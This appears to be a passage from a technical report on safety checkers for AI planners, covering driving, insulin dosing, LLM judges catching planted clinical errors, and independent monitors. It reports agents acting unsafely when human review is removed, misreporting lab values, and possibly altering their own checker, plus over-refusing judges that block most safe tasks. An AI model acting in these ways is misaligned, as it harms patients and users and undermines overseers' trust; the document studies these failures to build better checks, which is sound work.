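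The sets of possible positions grow quickly, which limits how far ahead the checker can usefully look. Suppose a pedestrian can walk at 2 m/s in any direction. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, and by then the pedestrian could be anywhere within 5 metres. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 5 seconds, which doubles the radius to 10 metres and quadruples the area, so more plans would fail the check. A fallback with gentler braking is therefore more comfortable but can make the car overcautious. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) discusses this trade-off and uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

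### How well the vehicle checks worked

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. For some of these, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds, steered from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. The checker let the BMW follow this planner for several seconds and then stopped it just in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved to avoid a foam pedestrian and a simulated vehicle that had cut in. The BMW had no collisions.

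The fallback worked in these experiments. To measure how often it would interrupt normal driving, the team recorded four manual drives along a busy 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checker on the recordings. In the drive with the most interruptions, the checker approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans (98.4%) and would have switched to the fallback 101 times.

The team examined each of the 101 cases and judged 47 of them justified. In 26, the driver was too close to the car in front. In 18, the sensors left too much uncertainty about the surroundings, and in 3, a pedestrian had stepped into the road. The other 54 were false alarms:

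- In 33 cases, the model lacked the rules on right of way, so it allowed for an oncoming car turning across the driver's path.
- In 14, the software that calculates the fallback failed to find one, probably because of numerical errors.
- In 7, all from a single incident, a car had turned into a parking area that was not on the map. The checker couldn't match it to a road, so it assumed that the car could go anywhere.

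The car's safety checker took about 36 milliseconds on average to predict other road users' positions and plan a fallback. Its longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff reports that the checker caused no loss of driving performance in simulations.

A car with a guarantee of legal safety may still crash if another driver runs a red light, and the method then establishes that the other driver was at fault. The prediction can adjust to someone who has started to break the rules, but by then the collision may be unavoidable. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect everything as soon as it comes into view.

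Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, applied the same kind of check to a language model. GPT-4o reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "slow down and stay in this lane". A program translates each one into temporal logic, and the checker works out whether the car can carry it out without entering a position that another vehicle might occupy. The car takes the first action that passes, or brakes hard if none does. The team ran 30 simulations in each of three motorway settings and counted how many ended without a collision:

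| What the checker considered | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal check (DiLu, an earlier system) | 93% | 53% | 77% |
| The likeliest future | 83% | 73% | 83% |
| Every possible future | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The check of the most likely future looked 3 seconds ahead and the check of every future only 1.6 seconds, so the results are not exactly comparable. In lighter traffic, the car travelled almost as far when it checked every future, averaging 113.6 metres compared with 114.4, and it braked hard less often. In denser traffic, it travelled 5% to 12% less far with this stricter check.

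Adding traffic rules to the strict check raised the share of time steps spent on the fallback from 4–8% to about 26%, largely because most simulations began with the car already too close to the one in front. In a separate test on recorded traffic, the check took an average of 0.033 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to make its suggestions.

### Insulin that is still working

A medical checker has to take its limits from physiology and the patient's own measurements, because no law limits how a body may respond to a drug. Insulin is a good example because a correct dose depends on earlier ones. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes can't make their own. They try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If it falls much too low, they can lose consciousness and die.

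Insulin under the skin can take hours to act fully. Doctors use the term "insulin on board" for the part of earlier doses that is still to take effect. A simple formula for the next dose subtracts it:

dose = (G − T) / S − A

G is the current glucose level, T is the target level, S is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers the level, and A is the insulin on board.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220, the target is 120, and one unit lowers it by 50. The patient took 4 units two hours ago, and half of that is still active. The formula gives (220 − 120) / 50 − 2 = 0, so the patient needs no more insulin. A checker that looked only at the size of the new dose would see nothing wrong with 2 units, which is an ordinary amount. Together with the 2 units still active, it would lower the level by 200, to 20 mg/dL, which could kill the patient. (The sum ignores any food that the patient is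 still digesting, and real dosing needs a clinician's advice.)

This calculation simulates one future, in which a unit lowers the level by exactly 50. A checker could also use bounds, as the cars do. Suppose that no insulin is active and that the patient's records put the effect of a unit somewhere between 40 and 80. The formula, which assumes 50, gives a dose of 2 units, but if the true effect is 80, the level falls to 60. To keep the level above 70 for any effect in that range, the checker has to limit the dose to about 1.8 units. If the true effect is only 40, that dose lowers the level to 148, which is above the target but still in the healthy range.

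### Fixed limits on a language model's dose

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a system in which a language model proposes insulin doses and explains them to the patient. The model can't operate the pump directly. Each dose first goes through a program with two fixed limits:

- **A cap on active insulin.** The program estimates the insulin on board and reduces any dose that would exceed the patient's maximum. If the maximum is 3 units and 2.5 are active, for example, a proposal of 1.5 units becomes 0.5.
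- **A lockout.** If glucose is already low and falling fast (for instance, below 100 and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute), the program cancels the dose and allows only the small background supply.

In one of Sarkar's examples, the patient's glucose is steady at 220 with 0.8 units active, and the model proposes 0.75 units. With the target and sensitivity assumed earlier, the formula would give 1.2 units, so the model's dose is more cautious. The model's explanation mentions the danger of "stacking" one dose on another. Sarkar does not count a good explanation as evidence of safety, because a model can produce an equally fluent explanation for a dangerous dose.

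Sarkar reports results for 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated adolescents, using a simulator that American regulators accept in place of some animal trials. With the better of two language models, the adults' glucose was in the healthy range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% in a simulation of people managing their own doses and making mistakes in estimating their food. But catastrophic failures, where glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600, were more common with the model, at 1.6% compared with 0.35%. Among the adolescents, the rate was about 1.5% compared with zero.

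A note under these figures describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so it is unclear how far they can be trusted. A clearer weakness of the design is that both limits can only reduce a dose, so they offer no protection when the model proposes too little insulin after a large meal.

*Guardian Angels in the Wild*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether language models can make plans that involve devices such as insulin pumps. Its 200 scenarios cover self-driving vehicles, insulin delivery, home devices and meeting management. The model writes a complete plan, and a simulator checks it before any device acts. If the plan is unsafe, the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If those fail, the system falls back to a safe option or hands the problem over.

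The leading models did well on the easy and medium scenarios but much worse on hard ones involving several devices. Plans for these can fail because the devices interact in ways that no single device would detect. Suppose a pump gives a patient insulin for dinner at seven, and the patient's car then takes a longer route to avoid traffic and arrives at eight. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the patient with falling glucose and no food for an hour. Language models that graded the plans also rated the ones for hard scenarios too highly, so the simulator matters most for those scenarios, where a fluent plan is most misleading.

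The benchmark's simulators are deterministic, so the same plan always has the same result. Passing therefore shows that a plan is safe only if the patient responds as simulated, and a real patient may respond differently.

### Learning which actions end badly

Simulators and bounds both need somebody to describe how the world works. This is difficult for a shopping website, and harder still for a person reading an agent's advice. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to make the predictions. Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on:

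value = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the smallest margin at any later time

The margin is the distance to failure, such as the metres between a car and the nearest obstacle or the dollars left in a budget. It is negative after a failure. Suppose a car can steer left, passing one obstacle at 4 metres and the next at 1 metre, or steer right, passing the first at 6 metres and then hitting the second. The smallest margin is 1 metre on the left and below zero on the right, so the value is 1 and the car should go left. A checker that looked only one step ahead would choose right, because that path passes the first obstacle at a greater distance.

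ReGuard allows a proposed action if it predicts that the situation will still be recoverable afterward. Otherwise it substitutes a fallback action, which it learned in the same training.

In one test, an agent had to get a shopping cart's total under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items costing $469.89. Every removal lowers the total, so a check that looks at one step at a time would approve any of them. An unguarded model used two of its five removals on items costing $14.47 and $23.95, left one costing $101.99 in the cart, and checked out at $118.98. ReGuard got the total down to $40.94. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training.

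ReGuard made more difference in a driving simulation, where it received a text description of the car's position and the obstacles. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, which the team limited to minimal reasoning, reached the goal in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A version of the guardrail given exact positions failed in 13.2%, so ReGuard came fairly close to the best this method could achieve.

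ReGuard's mistakes were mostly failures to flag unsafe actions. It let through 44% of the actions from which its fallback failed to recover, but wrongly flagged only about 1% of those from which the fallback recovered. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates how well its fallback will work.

Another experiment paired a capable fallback with a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. This hardly improved on the unguarded agent, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the fallback to steer away. A monitor therefore has to account for the time the fallback needs to avoid a crash.

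In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard just had to word it persuasively. With its advice, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver would listen only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Similarly, warning a doctor about a potassium order works only if the doctor acts on the warning.

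Agents that learn still need a model of the world. ReGuard learned from simulated failures, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of work have no simulator reliable enough for such training.

### When the model is wrong

A prediction, like a proof, is only as good as the model behind it.

The model may be wrong about the patient. The limit of 1.8 units in the earlier example is safe as long as one unit of insulin lowers glucose by no more than 80 mg/dL. If the patient has just been for a long run, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, one unit might lower it by 100 mg/dL, which is outside the range used in the check. The same dose would then take glucose from 220 to 40 mg/dL.

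An event that the model leaves out can do the same. Suppose a pump delivers 4 units for dinner, and the patient then feels sick and eats nothing. With no meal to offset it, the insulin could lower glucose by 200, even though the prediction was reasonable when the checker made it.

The input may also be wrong. Suppose glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute and the sensor runs ten minutes behind. When the sensor reads 110, the true level is about 80, but a lockout that begins below 100 has not started. Sarkar lists sensor lag, exercise and illness among the conditions that the insulin controller has yet to encounter.

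Errors in the model cause false alarms too. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a robot that judged whether a person was in danger by the direction they faced and their distance from a patch of lava. It blocked someone whose route ran near the lava but never touched it. The team also pointed out that the robot would not foresee a person zigzagging into the lava without ever facing it.

Designers can widen the range of futures, or use deliberately cautious estimates of the probability of harm, but too much caution would rule out almost every useful dose. It is therefore important to notice when the model has stopped fitting the patient. Several signs can reveal this:

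- **A measurement falls outside the predicted range.** If the checker predicted a level between 76 and 148 and the patient is at 60, then the model, the sensor or the record is wrong. One such reading is enough to justify holding the next dose.
- **The errors lean in one direction.** If the level keeps ending up 25 below the prediction, the patient is probably more sensitive to insulin than the model assumes, even if every reading is still in the healthy range.
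- **The proposal contradicts its own explanation.** Sarkar's design has a detector for cases such as a large dose alongside the words "glucose is falling rapidly". It discards the dose, returns to the background supply and alerts a person.
- **Stops cluster around one situation.** The seven false alarms about a single parked car pointed to a gap in the map.

The first two signs appear only after the agent has acted, so they help most when each action is small. Winfield and colleagues assumed that the other robot would travel in a straight line. It didn't quite do that, but their robot made a new prediction every half second, and the error shrank as the robots got closer. An insulin pump can work similarly, giving a little insulin and measuring glucose again a few minutes later.

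Before the first dose, a hospital can test the model by entering the patient's meals and doses from last week and comparing its predictions with the recorded glucose readings. If they don't match, there is little reason to trust the model's prediction for tonight. The test should exclude readings used to adjust the model and include any days when the patient was ill or exercised. It is also useful when the checker shares the planner's model, since the checker could otherwise make the same mistake as the planner and fail to catch it.

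## Asking a language model whether an action is safe

Rules and simulations miss hazards that nobody has put into them. Suppose a nurse's note mentions that a patient with low potassium has started using a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes are mostly potassium chloride, so the patient may already be taking extra potassium every day. Laboratory results don't show this source of potassium, and few designers would think to write a rule about salt substitutes. A language model that reads the note might infer the extra potassium, because its training text probably covered salt substitutes.

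A language model can assess a hazard that nobody listed in advance, but designers who use one instead of a symbolic checker give up proofs and consistent verdicts.

Either the planner or a separate model can judge whether an action is safe. Using the planner is simpler, but it relies on the planner to detect a danger it may have missed when it proposed the action.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

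If you ask a language model whether deleting every file on a computer is dangerous, it will almost certainly say yes. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, examined whether models also avoid such actions when working as agents. They collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky with simulated software tools, and made three tests from each run:

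1. **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description, such as "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance", and says whether the action is risky.
2. **Identification.** The model reads the run itself, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' responses, and says whether it is risky.
3. **Execution.** The model takes over the run just before the risky action and chooses what to do next. Another language model scores the safety of its choice from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

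Nine models from 2023 to early 2025 passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests, 60% to 88% of the identification tests, and only 5% to 26% of the execution tests. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller for more capable models or for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The short descriptions also made the danger easy to spot, with phrases such as "without verifying their importance". And the cases came from runs in which an agent had already gone wrong, so they were harder than ordinary work. Still, a model that recognises a risk in most runs but avoids it in about one in eight needs supervision when it plans.

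One likely reason is that nobody asks a working agent whether its next action is safe. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the agent's instructions, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 45% across eight models. They then added a verifier, a second copy of the same model that criticises each action before the agent carries it out. An "abstractor" first rewrites the run as a short general description, which makes the verifier's task more like the knowledge test. With the verifier and abstractor, the average rose to 69%, and helpfulness scores stayed about the same as with the guidelines alone.

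In one example, an agent was about to share financial data. Without the abstractor, the verifier objected to details such as the date range. With it, the verifier objected that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent. For a potassium order, the abstractor might reduce pages of laboratory results to "the agent orders potassium without checking the patient's kidneys", which is much easier to recognise as dangerous. But if the abstractor leaves out that the kidneys weren't checked, the verifier may miss the danger.

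### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a similar takeover test. They separated cases where the agent could safely do what the user asked from cases where it couldn't and had to warn the user, ask for confirmation, suggest something else or refuse. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% of cases where none did. For general-purpose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the ranges were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%.

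Models are fairly good at taking a safe route but much worse at stopping when there isn't one. This matters for the potassium order, because an agent that cannot find a creatinine result has no safe way to place it as requested.

The models also relied heavily on human oversight. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases that a model had handled safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action first. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. In one scenario, models that had withheld customers' personal data shared it when the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available. Language models graded all these actions, and their safety judgments matched human reviewers' 79% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

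*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compared judging a single action with planning a whole household task. In the first part, models judged 1,000 actions, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a hot stove burner. In the second, they planned 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with an average of 12 hazards. A simulator checked each plan for hazards before every action and again at the end. The safe success rate is the share of tasks that a model completed without causing any hazard.

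| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions called unsafe | Safe success rate, basic prompt | Safe success rate, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 23% | 36% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 16% | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 7% | 16% | 31% |

Part of the drop occurs because a long plan offers more chances to fail. If GPT-5-mini handled each of 12 hazards independently, with the 97.4% success rate it had on single actions, about 73% of its plans would be free of hazards (0.974¹²). Only 30% were with the basic prompt, compared with 70% when the model had safe example plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise. The number of hazards could therefore explain most of the failures that remained with this help, but not the much higher failure rate without it.

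Each model looked for hazards in its own plan and corrected them before execution. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's safe success rate from 54% to 64%, but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 53% to 48% because its revised plans completed far fewer tasks.

In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues gave slightly older models pictures of 161 household scenes and tested three kinds of safety reminder. With only a general reminder, GPT-4o met 62% of the safety conditions that arose. It met 91% when the prompt stated each condition, such as turning off the stove after use. When asked to name the hazards before planning, it identified only 53% of them. The main difficulty was therefore noticing the hazards. Naming them in the prompt helps, but someone then has to list them, which removes much of the reason for using a language model.

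Asking the planner to look for risks before it acts can also make it complete fewer tasks. GPT-4o completed 54% of the tasks with this step and 81% without it, and the share it completed safely was 34% in both cases.

Sometimes a model has the relevant information but doesn't use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as it processed cases written by physicians. Given one hazardous case and one harmless one, a simple classifier working from the model's internal activity would rank the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time. Yet the model's answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact size of the gap, but the answers clearly left out much of the information in the model's internal activity.

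### Making the planner check before it acts

Designers can build the safety question into the agent so that users don't have to ask it. *SafeMind* (2025) adds checks on the task, the plan, and each action to an agent based on GPT-4o. The task and plan checks draw on a collection of written cautions, such as a warning that water can short-circuit electronic devices. On the project's own benchmark, the agent obeyed the safety constraints in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the safest of five existing designs. It also completed more tasks, 93.8% compared with 87.1%.

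The written cautions came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark, and the researchers left those tasks out of the test. The agent may therefore do less well in a setting with unfamiliar hazards. It was weakest when the instruction itself was dangerous, such as to pour hot water near a dog, and acted safely in only 58% of these cases.

Models can be trained to check whether an action is safe before taking it. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained small models to follow a fixed loop. The model writes a plan, can add a separate safety check, and then either uses a tool or refuses and gives its reason. During training, the model attempts each task four times. A language model judge compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, for a total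 of 0 to 3. The model learns to produce attempts that score well, with smaller adjustments to the score for format and length.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks, up from 74%. When the team left the separate safety check out of the training, the model refused only 59%. That difference is unlikely to be chance, because six repeats of the full training gave rates between 75% and 94%. Results varied between models. Training reduced Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, but it also reduced its refusals of harmful tasks from 94% to 88%.

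The harmful tasks were malicious requests, so these results are better evidence of whether a model refuses to help a criminal than of whether it notices a failing kidney. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a model may not base its action on its own safety check.

Training a model on safety rules outside agent work seems to make it somewhat safer as an agent. *STAR-S* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety rules in single exchanges, and the model then behaved more safely in tasks that involved tools.

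### Planting errors to test a separate judge

A separate judge can look for danger without also having to finish the task. But it is hard to measure how good the judge is, because one that calls every action unsafe will catch every error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) addresses this with paired fault injection, in which the judge separately assesses a correct run and a copy with one planted error.

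The runs came from MedAgentBench. Two agents attempted its 300 tasks, plus 15 extra tasks that involved ordering potassium or magnesium. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and used a script to write correct runs where the agents had produced no suitable ones. Of the resulting 193 correct runs, 56 were scripted, including 32 of the 34 that ordered a drug.

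Each of 416 copies then received one error. If the final answer mentioned an altered dose, the answer was changed to match, so that a mismatch would not reveal the error. Another 60 copies received only harmless edits, such as a different order of fields, to check that the judges were not simply reacting to any change.

The measure of success is paired discrimination, Δ:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct one. If the judge flags only the faulty run in 48 of 60 pairs and only the correct run in 3, then Δ is (48 − 3) / 60 = 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

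Six open-weight models acted as judges: Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 trained on medical data.

### What the judge needs to see

Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges could see. These results are averages across the six judges when the instructions told them to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
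|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests to the record | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges were given only the final answer, they did no better than chance and flagged more than half of the correct runs. In many cases they could not have done better, because the correct and faulty runs ended with identical text. For example, an agent might skip a blood test and still give the same final answer.

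The record's responses made a large difference because they let the judge compare the agent's actions with the facts. A judge given an order for 30 mEq but not the potassium level cannot tell whether the dose is right. The wording of the instructions mattered much less, changing Δ by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

Showing the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it made values that the agent had misreported harder to catch (Δ fell by 0.18). Ghafouri did not test why, but repetition of the wrong value may explain it. If the record gives a potassium level of 3.2 and the agent's reasoning and final answer both give 4.2, the judge reads the wrong number twice, in a confident and consistent account, and the right number once, in a block of data. For most other errors, the requests and responses already contain the evidence, so the reasoning adds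 little. A hospital should probably keep the planner's explanation from the judge.

Some judges noticed a contradiction and still answered "safe". Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts on runs with misreported values, and nine acknowledged that the agent's value contradicted the record. These judges may have treated the wrong number as a reporting error rather than a danger because it did not change an order. But a doctor who reads a potassium level of 4.2 when the true level is 3.2 may decide that the patient needs no potassium. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap in planners between recognising a problem and making the right decision. The judge could instead list every contradiction it finds, and an ordinary program could stop the action if the list isn't empty.

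### Which errors the judges caught

The next table gives the share of planted errors caught by the rule-based checker, by the six judges on average, and by the judges' majority vote. The judges received the full run, including the agent's reasoning.

| Planted error | Number | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
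| Dose ten times too large or too small | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision that ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
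| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The judges were best at catching errors visible in a single request, such as a wrong unit or code. They did worse when they had to compare a decision with a laboratory result or notice that an order was missing. Voting made misreported values even harder to catch, because most of the judges tended to miss the same ones. Across all errors, combining the six judges raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85.

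Medical training did not help. MedGemma scored 0.73, while Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Nine overdoses are too few for a precise estimate, and one pair of models can't show whether medical training generally makes judges worse. But a hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model is safer.

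The study has important limits as a guide to live checking. The judges assessed recorded runs in which the server acknowledged orders without saving them, so the orders were only proposals. They could also read each run to the end, but a judge working before an action cannot know whether the agent will later report an order it never sent. Each faulty copy contained one error, the tasks were short, and no clinician reviewed the ratings of potential harm. The study also left out the leading proprietary models, which might do better.

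### Dividing the work between rules and a model

Ghafouri's rule-based checker and judges had different weaknesses. The checker caught every error of five types, including wrong patients, tenfold doses and skipped laboratory checks. The judges caught the wrong units and codes that the checker missed. The checker, a majority of the judges, or both caught 97% of the planted errors. The dozen or so they missed were all misreported values, one of the eight types planted.

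The 97% does not measure how often the combination would stop a safe order. Ghafouri chose the correct runs partly because they passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on them. The individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs, which could mean many false alarms in a hospital where real errors are rare.

*RoboSafe* (2025) combines the approaches differently, by having a language model write the rules while the robot works. Before each action, a separate model looks at the scene and retrieves similar cases from memory. It then writes a short test in code, for example that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer. An ordinary program runs the test and blocks the action if it fails. The experiments used simulated household robots with GPT-4o as the planner, so they reveal nothing about whether newer planners are safer. But they do allow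 a comparison with fixed rules and with a model that gives verdicts directly:

| Check before each action | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 66% | 91% |
| A model's verdict (ThinkSafe) | 8% | 24% |
| Tests written by a model (*RoboSafe*) | 5% | 89% |

The fixed rules missed most of the dangers. The model's direct verdicts stopped almost all of them, but also blocked three-quarters of the safe tasks. Having the model write a specific test avoided most of these false alarms, perhaps because the model had to identify what made the action dangerous. The method handled dangers that develop over several steps, such as leaving a stove on, much less well. Only 37% of those plans were safe with the check, up from 10% without it. A program runs each test, but the model may write a different test next time, so the method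 is less consistent than a symbolic checker.

It makes sense for a hospital to use rules to check everything that a program can look up or calculate, including the patient's identity, the dose, the age of a blood result, the required tests, and whether a reported value matches the record. This fits with VerAct, where language models acting as verifiers often made mistakes with time and arithmetic. The hospital could also add rules for units and codes if it has reliable reference tables. Ghafouri's checker caught none of the wrong codes, but a program with the right table could catch many.

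The model can then focus on what the rules can't cover, such as whether an order fits the doctor's request or whether a note mentions something dangerous. It should be able to stop an order that the rules allow, but not approve one that they block. It is still uncertain how well a model would do this. Ghafouri's planted errors involved patient numbers, doses, codes, laboratory values and missing steps, so the study did not test whether a judge would notice the salt substitute in the nurse's note.

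## Separating the checker from the planner

A checker helps only if it catches the planner's mistakes. Designers therefore have to decide whether the two can share a language model, data, hardware or an author. Sharing saves time and money, but a single fault can then cause errors in both.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a patient's potassium was 3.2 on Monday, and on Friday an import program copies that result into the hospital's record with Friday's date. The planner reads the entry and proposes 30 mEq of potassium. The checker reads the same entry, accepts the result as recent, and calculates the same dose. But the patient has taken potassium all week and the true level is now 5.0, so the order would push it above the normal range. A second checker would also approve the order if it read the same entry.

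Even a partial overlap between the planner's mistakes and the checker's makes the check less effective. Suppose the planner gets 1 in 1,000 orders dangerously wrong, and the checker misjudges 1 in 1,000. If these mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous order gets through about once in a million. But suppose every mistake falls within the 1% of cases where the record is confusing, and each program independently gets a tenth of those cases wrong. Both are then wrong in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

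Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that when one of two programs fails, the other is usually more likely to fail too, because the case is probably a hard one. Experiments with separately written programs found the same thing. Having two programs still helps on average, but it is very difficult to work out how much it helps in a particular system.

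A checker can repeat the planner's mistakes if both rely on the same data. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings. Airbus flight controls use deliberately different programs to guard against design faults, but that algorithm had no different backup. Agents can share data in less obvious ways. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that several agents repeating a conclusion from one logbook entry do not independently confirm it.

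A second copy of the planner's model can be a useful checker. Tang and colleagues' verifier was such a copy, and it made agents considerably safer. Using a different model may help less than designers hope, since Ghafouri's six judges tended to miss the same misreported values. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give two likely reasons: leading models learn from much of the same data, and all the checkers examine the same plan.

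If the checker and the planner run on the same computer, a crash can stop the checker just when the planner is misbehaving. An agent with broad access to that computer could also alter the checker. Running identical copies of the checker on several machines protects against a machine failing, but not against programming errors, which every copy shares.

Digital Mars' *Designing Safe Software Systems Part 2* describes the strictest way to keep the planner and checker from sharing an author, which is common in aviation. Separate teams, who may not talk to each other, use different algorithms, programming languages and processors, and a third group looks for accidental similarities. This is expensive, and it doesn't help if both teams receive the same faulty specification. For example, if a hospital's specification doesn't mention kidneys, neither team will write a rule about them.

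### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby suggest making the second system so simple that it may have no dangerous faults. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The first has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless. It was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The second is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software.

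Let *p*A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple one has any dangerous flaw. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is flawed, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does. Then:

probability that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B

With *p*A at 1 in 1,000 and *p*B at 1 in 100, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The two probabilities can be multiplied because the simple system either has a flaw or doesn't, regardless of which demand comes next. But people have to estimate both numbers, and one mistaken belief could make both estimates too optimistic.

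This approach could save a lot of testing. According to IEC (2000), part of an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, it takes 300 runs without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in 100 demands. By the same arithmetic, showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands would take about 300,000 runs. For a very simple checker, engineers can instead examine every rule and try to prove that the code obeys them all. The bound still holds only if the whole checker is right, including its inputs, so a checker with perfect code is not perfect if it reads a misdated blood result.

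### The safety bag

In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing a checker of this kind called Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking that controls points and signals so that trains cannot take conflicting routes. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, describe two channels with different designs, which provide safety, and triplicated components, which keep the system running when one breaks.

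In the Elektra railway interlocking system, one channel works out how to carry out a signaller's request. The other, the "safety bag" that Klein described in 1991, checks each command against its own rules and either permits or blocks it. For example, if the first channel tries to turn a signal green, the safety bag can require that the points are locked and that no other train has a conflicting route. An early prototype was to have only 100 to 200 such rules, written in a language for expert systems. The rules don't need to cover timetables or find the best route. By January 2002, an Elektra system was controlling 188 sets of points at a marshalling yard in Wels, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002).

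The safety bag also has an entry in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The 2000 text, since replaced by a second edition (IEC, 2010), defined it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. Its only purpose is to ensure that the main computer takes "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". For a potassium order, it would block 300 mEq but might permit a harmless dose that is too small to help.

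Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* stresses that a monitor like this must be able to block or override the main system. The monitor must also cover every route to the equipment, because a checker on the ordering screen can't stop an order that the agent writes directly to the pharmacy's database.

Blocking works well on a railway because a stopped train is usually safe, but it can't treat a patient whose potassium is dangerously low.

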